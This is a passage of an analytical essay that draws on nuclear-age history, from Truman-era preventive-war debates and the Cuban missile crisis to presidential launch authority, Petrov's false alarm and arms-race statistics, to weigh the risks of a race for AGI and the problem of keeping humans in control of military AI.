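The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* is the key study of how this changing balance affected policy. It argues that American officials believed their nuclear superiority was running out, and that this influenced how much risk they would accept. They were cautious early in the Korean War, when they felt weak, and more willing to escalate once their build-up took effect. Trachtenberg's 1999 essay *Making Grand Strategy* adds that NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, called for enough military power to force the Soviets to retreat without a shot, although people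 remember it as a defensive document. The build-up took two years, by which time Truman was leaving office, and the Eisenhower administration settled on a defensive strategy by the end of 1954.

Historians disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. Trachtenberg thinks the impulse towards it was much stronger than many scholars realised. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, Richard Betts and Jost Dülffer find him a little too enthusiastic on this point. RAND considers it almost certain that Eisenhower never came close to adopting the policy. But even on RAND's account, people in senior positions repeatedly proposed it to presidents. This gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more tempted to attack than one that is behind.

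The plainest reason not to attack was that an attack probably wouldn't have worked. At the end of 1946, the air force had only 30 bombers that could carry atomic weapons, and its maps of the Soviet Union dated from before the war. In May 1949, a military committee reported that the planned atomic offensive would cause six to eight million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee expected the Soviet government to survive and its army to still be able to advance quickly into Western Europe. A 1955 study predicted 60 million deaths, with no high assurance of destroying the Soviet atomic force. In the earlier example of a declining state, p1 would therefore be low and c would be high.

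Because of secrecy, most people in the debate didn't know how weak the American arsenal was. Even Truman got no formal briefing on the number of bombs until April 1947, and the figure shocked him. Some of the generals who did know argued for war anyway. Other officials knew that these generals had an interest in a strategy that would bring the air force more money.

No one had a plan for what would follow victory in a preventive war. Eisenhower thought occupying the Soviet Union was far beyond American resources. Soviet retaliation would have hit American allies in Europe. The public was also opposed. In a 1954 poll, fewer than 14 percent of Americans agreed that the country should go to war while it still had the advantage.

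RAND concludes that the main obstacle to preventive war was moral, because so many officials and citizens thought that starting one would be wrong. That may be true, but it's hard to test, because presidents had both moral and practical reasons not to attack. None of them had to turn down a preventive war that looked easy to win with few losses. AGI might give a leader that choice if it could disable an enemy's forces without killing millions and then do much of the work of an occupation.

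Truman also made little diplomatic use of the monopoly. As The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World* points out, he didn't threaten to use the bomb to hurry Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, to end the Berlin blockade, or to save the Chinese Nationalists in 1949. People who doubt that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage can cite this restraint. But the comparison is limited, because threatening to destroy cities is a poor way to win a minor dispute, while AGI could give a government many milder ways to apply pressure.

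### The plan for international control

Groves's alternative to supremacy was a world agreement, and in June 1946 the United States proposed one. Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, suggested an international authority that would control uranium and every plant able to make bomb material. The authority would have the right to inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

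The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. American leaders thought their offer was unusually generous, but Soviet leaders thought it would open their country to foreign inspectors and stop their research while the Americans kept their bombs and expertise. Stalin had ordered a crash programme the previous August, and he probably wouldn't have given it up on any terms Washington could accept. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini during the talks. The UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

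Sceptics use this failure to argue that governments would never put AGI under international control. It does show a timing problem. The leading country won't give up its advantage until it can check on the others, and they won't accept checks that keep them behind. Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by reaching an agreement before anyone has AGI, when no government would have to give up a finished weapon. That was no longer possible in 1946, because the United States had built the atomic bomb the year before.

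The failed proposal also increased suspicion of the Soviets. According to RAND, Eisenhower reasoned in 1953 that because the Soviets had blocked international control, they must be planning to use atomic weapons aggressively. He overlooked the more ordinary explanation that they didn't want to remain weaker than the United States. A government that rejected a one-sided offer on AGI might face the same suspicion.

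### The missile gap and the gamble in Cuba

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had few ways to count the missiles, so they estimated how many the factories could build. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States faced a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

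| Source of the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| US intelligence in 1958, forecasting for about 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US intelligence in June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| US intelligence in September 1961, with better satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Later historical accounts, for 1961 | About 4 |

The missile gap favored the United States, which had dozens of intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines by the end of 1961. Kennedy kept expanding the force, which grew to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Writers who think fear of Chinese AI is exaggerated see a parallel here. Khrushchev's boasts are also a warning, because a country that is behind may try to look strong by encouraging its rival to overestimate it, and so provoke a build-up it can't match.

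Better information didn't calm both sides. In October 1961 Kennedy's administration announced publicly that the United States was far ahead, so Khrushchev knew his bluff had failed. The following May he decided to send shorter-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. RAND lists several motives for his decision, including pressure over divided Berlin and resentment of American missiles in Turkey.

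An American spy plane photographed the first missile sites on 14 October 1962. Analysts thought that some of the missiles would be ready within a week, after which attacking them would be much more dangerous. Kennedy and his advisers therefore had to decide whether to act before a shift in power was complete. The shift was small. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the missiles didn't significantly change the nuclear balance, and the United States kept an overwhelming lead. But the group worried about American credibility and the coming elections, and it quickly decided to get the missiles out even at the risk of nuclear war. AI Frontiers cites Kennedy's own estimate that the chance of such a war was between one in three and even.

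Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. His military experts couldn't guarantee that a strike would destroy every missile, and his brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Kennedy and his advisers didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, although historians still dispute whether local commanders could have fired them without permission. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

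Rendall and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival's superintelligence. The crisis supports their claim well, because Kennedy took that risk over a much smaller threat. It is also evidence that leaders look for a slower option than an attack. The blockade gave leaders time because Soviet ships were still at sea. A government could similarly block shipments of AI chips, but that wouldn't stop a project that already had enough of them.

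### Two superpowers consider attacking China

Proposals for deniable sabotage of AI projects have a precedent in the Kennedy administration's discussions of attacking China's nuclear facilities. Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s, and he thought Mao Zedong might be willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of Chinese lives. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to describe his administration's response. One official recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his diary that a White House meeting in June 1963 touched on an "accidental drop". The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014)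 restored that passage to the record. Officials also talked with Taiwan's government about a commando raid.

In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev said China was years away from being a nuclear power and showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in December that a conventional attack was feasible, but recommended considering the use of nuclear weapons.

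American intelligence wasn't good enough for either. The State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), an official estimate from that summer, reported substantial gaps. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, as every other country's had, but the one China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production might have missed the plant that enriched the uranium.

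By then Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had persuaded many officials that they could live with a Chinese bomb. He argued that China would probably use it to deter attacks and would not behave more recklessly. He also argued that an air strike would do heavy political damage and that China could rebuild. Henry Rowan of the Defense Department objected that Robert Johnson was considering only the near future. The Soviet arsenal had also started small, Rowan said, and a strike could delay China's program by two to five years. President Johnson faced an election in November 1964, and his senior advisers opposed attacking alone but were still willing to attack with Soviet help. In September the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the problem with the Soviet ambassador, who avoided the subject.

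In the decades that followed, China never built the large arsenal that Rowan had feared, and RAND finds that China didn't use the bomb to bully its neighbours. The worries had some basis, though, because China's example and its help to Pakistan may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Five years later the superpowers had reversed roles. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear that it wouldn't approve. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October and put their forces on alert, but they also agreed to border talks. It's still unclear whether the Soviet leaders meant to attack or only to frighten China into negotiating.

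Supporters of MAIM could cite 1969 as a case in which a threat of sabotage brought a rival to negotiate, but China kept building nuclear weapons, and within three years Mao received President Nixon in Beijing. The Soviet Union had pushed China towards the United States, a stronger enemy than China itself. In both cases the would-be attacker wanted the other superpower's consent and didn't get it. A country considering an attack on an AGI project today would have no comparable third power to ask, because the United States and China are themselves the two leaders.

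### Treaties that satellites could check

The superpowers eventually limited parts of their competition. The treaty that Harriman negotiated in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them. It left out underground tests because policing those would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which Khrushchev refused.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more of them to get through, and both would end up poorer and no safer. When American officials made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he was indignant at the idea of giving up a defence, but his government signed the treaty five years later. It allowed each country to defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors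 each, and a 1974 agreement reduced the number of areas to one.

Each side could check compliance with the treaty by satellite because a nationwide defence needed enormous fixed radars that took years to build. The treaty limited where such radars could stand and which way they could face. It also banned mobile and space-based systems, which would have been harder to count, and prohibited each side from hiding its work from the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

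The competition moved to whatever the treaties left out. A companion agreement to the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers, but satellites couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, so both countries fitted more. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy as a "continuous search for superiority", both before and after the treaties. In the same year as the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons. The convention had no inspection system, and research on such weapons looks much like vaccine research. The Soviet government went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme.

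AI resembles each of these technologies in some respects. Inspectors could count chips and data centres as they once counted launchers, but better algorithms would let a country do more with the same number of chips, as extra warheads did with launchers. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, think AI is closer to the biological case. They argue that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, whereas inspectors checking for military AI would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware.

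AI Frontiers is more hopeful about detecting superintelligence projects in particular. Such a project would need vast computing clusters and a lot of electricity, and spies could notice where the top researchers were going. These signs would help inspectors find the large sites but wouldn't show what was happening inside, and companies also build huge data centres for ordinary business.

The commentary adds that monitoring needn't be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty both sides should tolerate. The Cold War treaties survived some cheating because each superpower had thousands of warheads, so one illegal radar couldn't change the balance between them. This may not carry over to AI, because if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a single hidden project could be enough to gain it. Governments that believed this would need much better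 monitoring than the ABM Treaty had.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Countries couldn't hide their early nuclear tests for long. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, and analysts used the dust from China's to work out what the bomb contained. The CIA had expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, but the dust allowed it to correct the error. Outsiders would have no comparable evidence that a developer had reached AGI, and the developer could use it privately for months. Leaders might therefore learn of a rival's success too late, or react to one that hadn't happened. This makes the missile gap, when Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force, a better guide to AI than the nuclear tests.

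Governments owned the bomb from the start. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, and a 1946 law gave it control of nuclear material and secrets. Private companies, by contrast, build frontier AI and sell access to it. A president who halted AI development would damage companies, investors and customers, whereas Truman could have stopped making bombs without hurting any other industry. Treaties on AI would also have to bind firms that have their own reasons to go faster. Commercial interests did play some part in the Cold War. Air force generals also had something to gain from a strategy of striking first, just as AI executives who warn of a race with China may gain contracts or lighter regulation, though their warnings could still be right.

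A bomb is also only a weapon, while AI can help with medicine and office work too, so countries would give up far more by holding back. Truman couldn't do much with bombs except threaten mass killing, and he couldn't have governed the Soviet Union afterwards. An AGI monopoly might help a leader spy, persuade, out-produce rivals and administer territory, which makes the peaceful outcome of the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 less reassuring. But a general technology tends to spread through an economy gradually, so there might be no sudden monopoly to exploit.

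Each side's ability to retaliate in kind eventually restrained the nuclear powers. AGI has no clear equivalent, because a country that lost its data centres couldn't necessarily use AI to punish the attacker, and a country that gained superintelligence first might be able to prevent any response. But countries would still have their nuclear weapons. In 1948 the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack only by sending its army into Western Europe, and even that made American planners hesitate. China today could destroy American cities. As long as it can, an attack on either country's AI programme would be riskier than anything Truman's generals proposed.

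Theft shortened the nuclear monopoly and could shorten an AI monopoly more. Spies at Los Alamos, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and train a workforce, which took four years. A thief who copied the weights of an AGI could skip nearly all of the equivalent work. This makes a long lead less dependable, but it also gives a country that is behind another reason to spy rather than attack.

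The cases about mistaken beliefs apply most closely to AI, because they depend on secrecy and fear rather than on the physics of bombs. The treaties are the least applicable, since their success depended on hardware that was visible to satellites.

### One rivalry, told by its survivors

Some historians would hesitate to draw even these lessons. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, says that good historians embrace uncertainty and context and resist generalising. He admits that this disappoints policymakers, who want to know what to do. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the leading theories and histories still fail to explain important American decisions about nuclear weapons. If scholars can't agree on why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, they can hardly say whether the same causes would keep an AGI race peaceful.

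Strategists can answer that leaders will use the comparison anyway, and will use it badly if nobody studies it. The nuclear race is also the closest case of great powers competing for a technology that each thought might decide its survival, and it left extensive records. Trachtenberg takes a middle position that seems right for AGI. He distrusts grand strategies but thinks people can learn from past decisions by asking what a leader could have done with the information available. Someone who has studied the Cuban missile crisis this way will know to ask what slower options each government would have in an AGI crisis, though not whether China would bomb an American data centre.

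Nobody can estimate the probability of war from these seven cases, because nearly all come from one rivalry and they influenced one another. The missile gap helped cause the Cuban crisis, which helped produce the test ban. The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Cold War carried a 10% or a 50% risk of nuclear war. Learning that there was no war raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 64%. Estimating how often rivalries lead to war requires data on many rivalries, most of which did not involve nuclear weapons.

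Officials who took part in these decisions also wrote the history, and they had reputations to protect. Bundy claimed in 1988 that the talk of attacking China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but Burr and Richelson later found the contingency plans. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he had always opposed even the thought of preventive war, but RAND reports that his diary shows him considering a nuclear ultimatum to Stalin. Gentile thinks Truman and others projected the later idea of deterrence onto the late 1940s, when military plans aimed at winning a war. The official American record of the June 1963 meeting left out the "accidental drop". If such documents keep turning up, the Cold War will probably look more dangerous. Historians also know much less about decisions in Moscow and Beijing, so the evidence is thinnest on how a country that is falling behind decides what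 to do.

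## Who could order the use of nuclear weapons

The bomb is the closest precedent for one person controlling a decisive technology. Truman and Eisenhower could reject preventive war because the president decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Nobody planned this arrangement from the start, and Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for it and that "History had given him this power."

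### How the decision came to the president

Truman had little to do with the order that destroyed Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to a directive that General Groves drafted in July 1945 and that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved. The directive ordered the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

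Presidential control of nuclear weapons began after Nagasaki, when Truman wanted to stop the atomic bombing. On 10 August Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied the same day that nobody was to use it on Japan without the president's express authority. Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

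The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bombs from the army to a civilian commission whose members the president appointed. Only the president could tell the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The early bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. When the defence secretary asked for military custody during the Berlin blockade of 1948, Truman refused, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left that decision to the president. Truman also refused to give Britain a veto, although American bombers flew from British bases.

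Eisenhower loosened this control because a surprise attack might leave no time to reach him. In 1956 he gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack if they couldn't contact the president in time. McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy in 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Until Lyndon Johnson revised them in 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions as warning systems and communications improved, and the last known one ended in 1992.

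By Kennedy's time the armed forces held most of the weapons, and many were lightly guarded at allied bases in Europe. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command. Other weapons got locks later, but Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997, submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders could technically launch.

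These locks stop a rogue officer from launching nuclear weapons, but they don't stop a president from rashly ordering a launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that past reforms aimed to prevent launches the president hadn't authorised, while today's proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

### A launch order, step by step

The American system is designed for a president who may have to act very quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that time. Some analysts think this would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle reconstructs the launch procedure from official documents and interviews with former officials.

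1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch. Warning crews judge whether the attack is real, and officers bring senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference.
2. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may give advice, but the president can ignore them or decide without them.
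3. The president picks an option from a book in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide always keeps nearby. Military lawyers have already reviewed these options. The president can also ask for a new plan if there is time.
4. The president reads out a code from a card to a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon. The code proves the president's identity but doesn't unlock any weapons.
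5. The command centre sends the forces an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. This can take one minute.
6. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. Missiles on land can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and missiles on submarines after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, but disobeying a legal one is a serious crime. Only the staff of the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough about the situation to judge whether an order was legal. Crews in underground bunkers wouldn't know why the order had come, and they are trained to presume it is legal. Five two-person crews control each group of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch them even if the other three refuse.

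A president who wanted to strike with no warning of an incoming attack would need the same people, but they would have time to ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers should ask for more information rather than refuse. He thinks it implausible that they would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. No officer has ever had to refuse a president's nuclear order, so both views are predictions.

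Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, worries more about an erratic president during a war, when a strike is easier to justify. For example, he says an attack that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones could be lawful if the president's advisers could show that it would have that effect. In a crisis, that evidence might come from the same few people who proposed the strike.

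### Attempts to restrain a president

Senior US officials have twice tried to ensure that officers consulted them before carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before obeying such an order. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if Donald Trump gave one. Milley had also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States wasn't planning to attack.

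Neither man had the authority to stop a launch. Milley told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Officers could have ignored both men's instructions, and it's uncertain what either man could have done if called. The interventions also put unelected officials in the way of an elected president, which is close to what Truman wanted to prevent.

Some members of Congress want a legal check instead. In January 2025 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill that would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike. In May Representative Scott Peters proposed that the defence secretary certify to Congress that any such order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that lawyers could argue over what counts as a first strike when an attack seems imminent, and that a veto might unconstitutionally limit the commander-in-chief.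 The defence secretary also owes the job to the president and might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, and she considers this a reason to abolish them.

Her objections are strongest when missiles are already on their way. A president planning a first strike in peacetime could usually wait an hour for a second opinion, so the need for speed is a poor argument against requiring one.

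### The Russian and Chinese systems

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase, called the Cheget. Officially the president decides, but outsiders don't know whether the order would work if the other two refused to cooperate.

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leaders could switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checked whether the military command was still in contact. If there had been explosions and the command was out of contact, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting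 launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Rendall and colleagues cite this "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The precedent is only partial, because the Soviet Union didn't adopt a version without the officers, which the designers had considered. But officers alone in a bunker might not have felt free to refuse when every instrument indicated that their country was under nuclear attack. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could turn it on and wait. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was still in service, but outsiders can't check how much of it is now automatic.

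The Communist Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, controls China's nuclear forces. It's not publicly known whether Xi could order a launch alone. By early 2026, investigations of senior generals had left only one other active member on the commission, so even if a launch requires a collective decision, that might not restrain him much. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so many people had to help prepare a launch. American officials believe that it now keeps some missiles loaded and is preparing to be able to launch on warning of an attack. That would leave less time to object and fewer people who could.

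### Arkhipov and Petrov

The two most famous refusals were Soviet. Historians agree on the basic facts of the first. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships trapped the submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted by the heat and had lost contact with Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine B-59, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, helped calm Savitsky down. Another submarine commander from the mission doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby,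 which the captain could have mistaken for an attack. There is only weak evidence for the vote described in popular versions, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone voted no.

Stanislav Petrov's case is better documented. He was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war with five missiles and he didn't trust the new system. Investigators later found that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

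People disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm the attack. But US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and a report of a real attack would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide.

Petrov relied on his sense of how a real attack would look, which the satellites couldn't measure. A program that passed on every detection would have reported five missiles. Better AI might have recognised the sunlight. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make nuclear decisions more rational, but they warn that it might miss things people grasp intuitively.

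Replacing people would also remove some dangers. If Orlov was right, automation would have replaced Savitsky as well as Arkhipov. People also cause false alarms, as in 2018, when a Hawaii emergency worker mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. We can't tell from these incidents whether people make nuclear forces safer on average. But although giving one person launch authority allows speed and civilian control, that person may still depend on subordinates to catch a terrible mistake.

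### Promises to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

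The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi mentions human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy, which the Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026, also keeps a human involved in "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Petrov's job was to inform the decision to use the weapons, so a country could replace him with software and still keep the 2024 promise. It could also keep that promise if AI interpreted the warning, ranked the options and recommended one, even if the president had only minutes to question any of it before making the final choice.

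Both governments have since restated the principle separately, but the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and weren't discussing how to enforce it. In September, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported a new line of communication on AI. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, which Xinhua (2026) published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, doesn't mention AI. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) adds that the declaration contains no steps for managing the risks, and that American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023.

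A day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would cover conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

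New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the subject of the 2024 statement "low-hanging fruit", because national leaders are unlikely to want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. Rendall and colleagues are less confident. They think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, because it could fear that its leaders wouldn't survive long enough to retaliate. The same fear was behind Perimeter, and an AI race could revive it. A promise to keep humans in control would then offer little reassurance, because inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether a computer needed a human's approval or only displayed a request for it.

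### Why the bomb didn't make presidents dictators

Nixon had sole authority over thousands of nuclear weapons in August 1974, and he still had to resign. The Supreme Court had ordered him to give up his tapes, and his party's leaders in Congress had told him that he had lost their support. Nuclear weapons couldn't help him with either problem, since a threat to bomb American cities would have been absurd. He still needed officials and soldiers to cooperate for everything except destruction, such as arresting a judge, counting votes or running a ministry.

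The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb changed the presidency by accustoming Americans to official secrecy and to presidents who could start wars without Congress. These changes made presidents less accountable, but presidents still lost elections and left office.

AGI could do the everyday work of government, which nuclear weapons can't, so the nuclear chain of command would be a dangerous model for controlling it. Locks, codes and spare launch crews ensure that only the president can order a launch and that the order is carried out. If a government built the same guarantees into AI that ran its police and ministries, it would protect the system from rogue officers, but nobody would be left to resist a president who abused it.

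The usual defence of sole authority, that a president may have ten minutes to answer a nuclear attack, is also much weaker for AGI. Most of what a government would do with AGI, including nearly everything that could entrench a leader, has no such deadline. Requiring the consent of a court or a legislature would take some time, but outside a military emergency a government could usually wait.

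## Statistics on arms races, attacks on weapons programmes and personal rule

Most of the evidence from the nuclear age comes from a few governments in one long rivalry. Political scientists have also collected data on many countries to test whether wars tend to follow arms races, or whether unchecked leaders start more conflicts. Such data can reveal patterns that no single case could, but the causes of those patterns are much harder to identify.

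### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He fitted curves to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, and combined the two countries' rates into an index of arms races. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

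In a statistics lesson for students, Miller (2025) goes through the objections to this result. Wallace split the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of countries, including one between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, so most of his cases came from a few huge conflicts. His index could also indicate an arms race when only one side was arming. He never published the scores, and other researchers couldn't reproduce them.

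Diehl (1983) tried to repeat the study in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*. He counted an arms race only if both countries had raised military spending by an average of at least 8% a year for three years. Thirteen disputes met that standard, and three of them became wars. In 1997 Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a link between arming and war in every combination, and leaving out the controversial pairs from the world wars barely changed the result.

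All these studies start with a dispute and look back for an arms race, so they would miss any arms race that frightened two countries into avoiding disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison dealt with this in 2005 by starting with pairs of rival states and identifying their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Miller modelled a newer data set on theirs, but he looks only at confrontations that happened and warns that his measure is unfinished.

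| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 between major powers, 1816–1965 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 between major powers, 1816–1970 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 257 between major powers, 1816 to the early 1990s | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 2,324 between rival states since the nineteenth century | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

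Diehl's sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, since one war fewer would have cut his 23% to 15%. Sample's result is much harder to attribute to chance. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of her 53 disputes should have become wars, and a gap as large as the one she found would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000. In her count and Miller's, a dispute that follows an arms race is roughly three times as likely to become a war. But about three-quarters of such disputes ended without war, and 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data began without an arms race.

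Arms races may also result from the danger of war rather than cause it. Countries that expect a war buy weapons, and a bitter quarrel over territory can lead to both an arms race and a war. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 200 of them between bitter enemies. Arms races precede 100 of those 200 disputes and 50 of the other 800. With or without an arms race, 30% of the disputes between bitter enemies become wars, as do 4% of the others. Then 32 of the 150 disputes that follow an arms race become wars (21%), compared with 60 of the other 850 (7%). These rates are very close to Miller's result, even though arms races cause none of the wars in this example.

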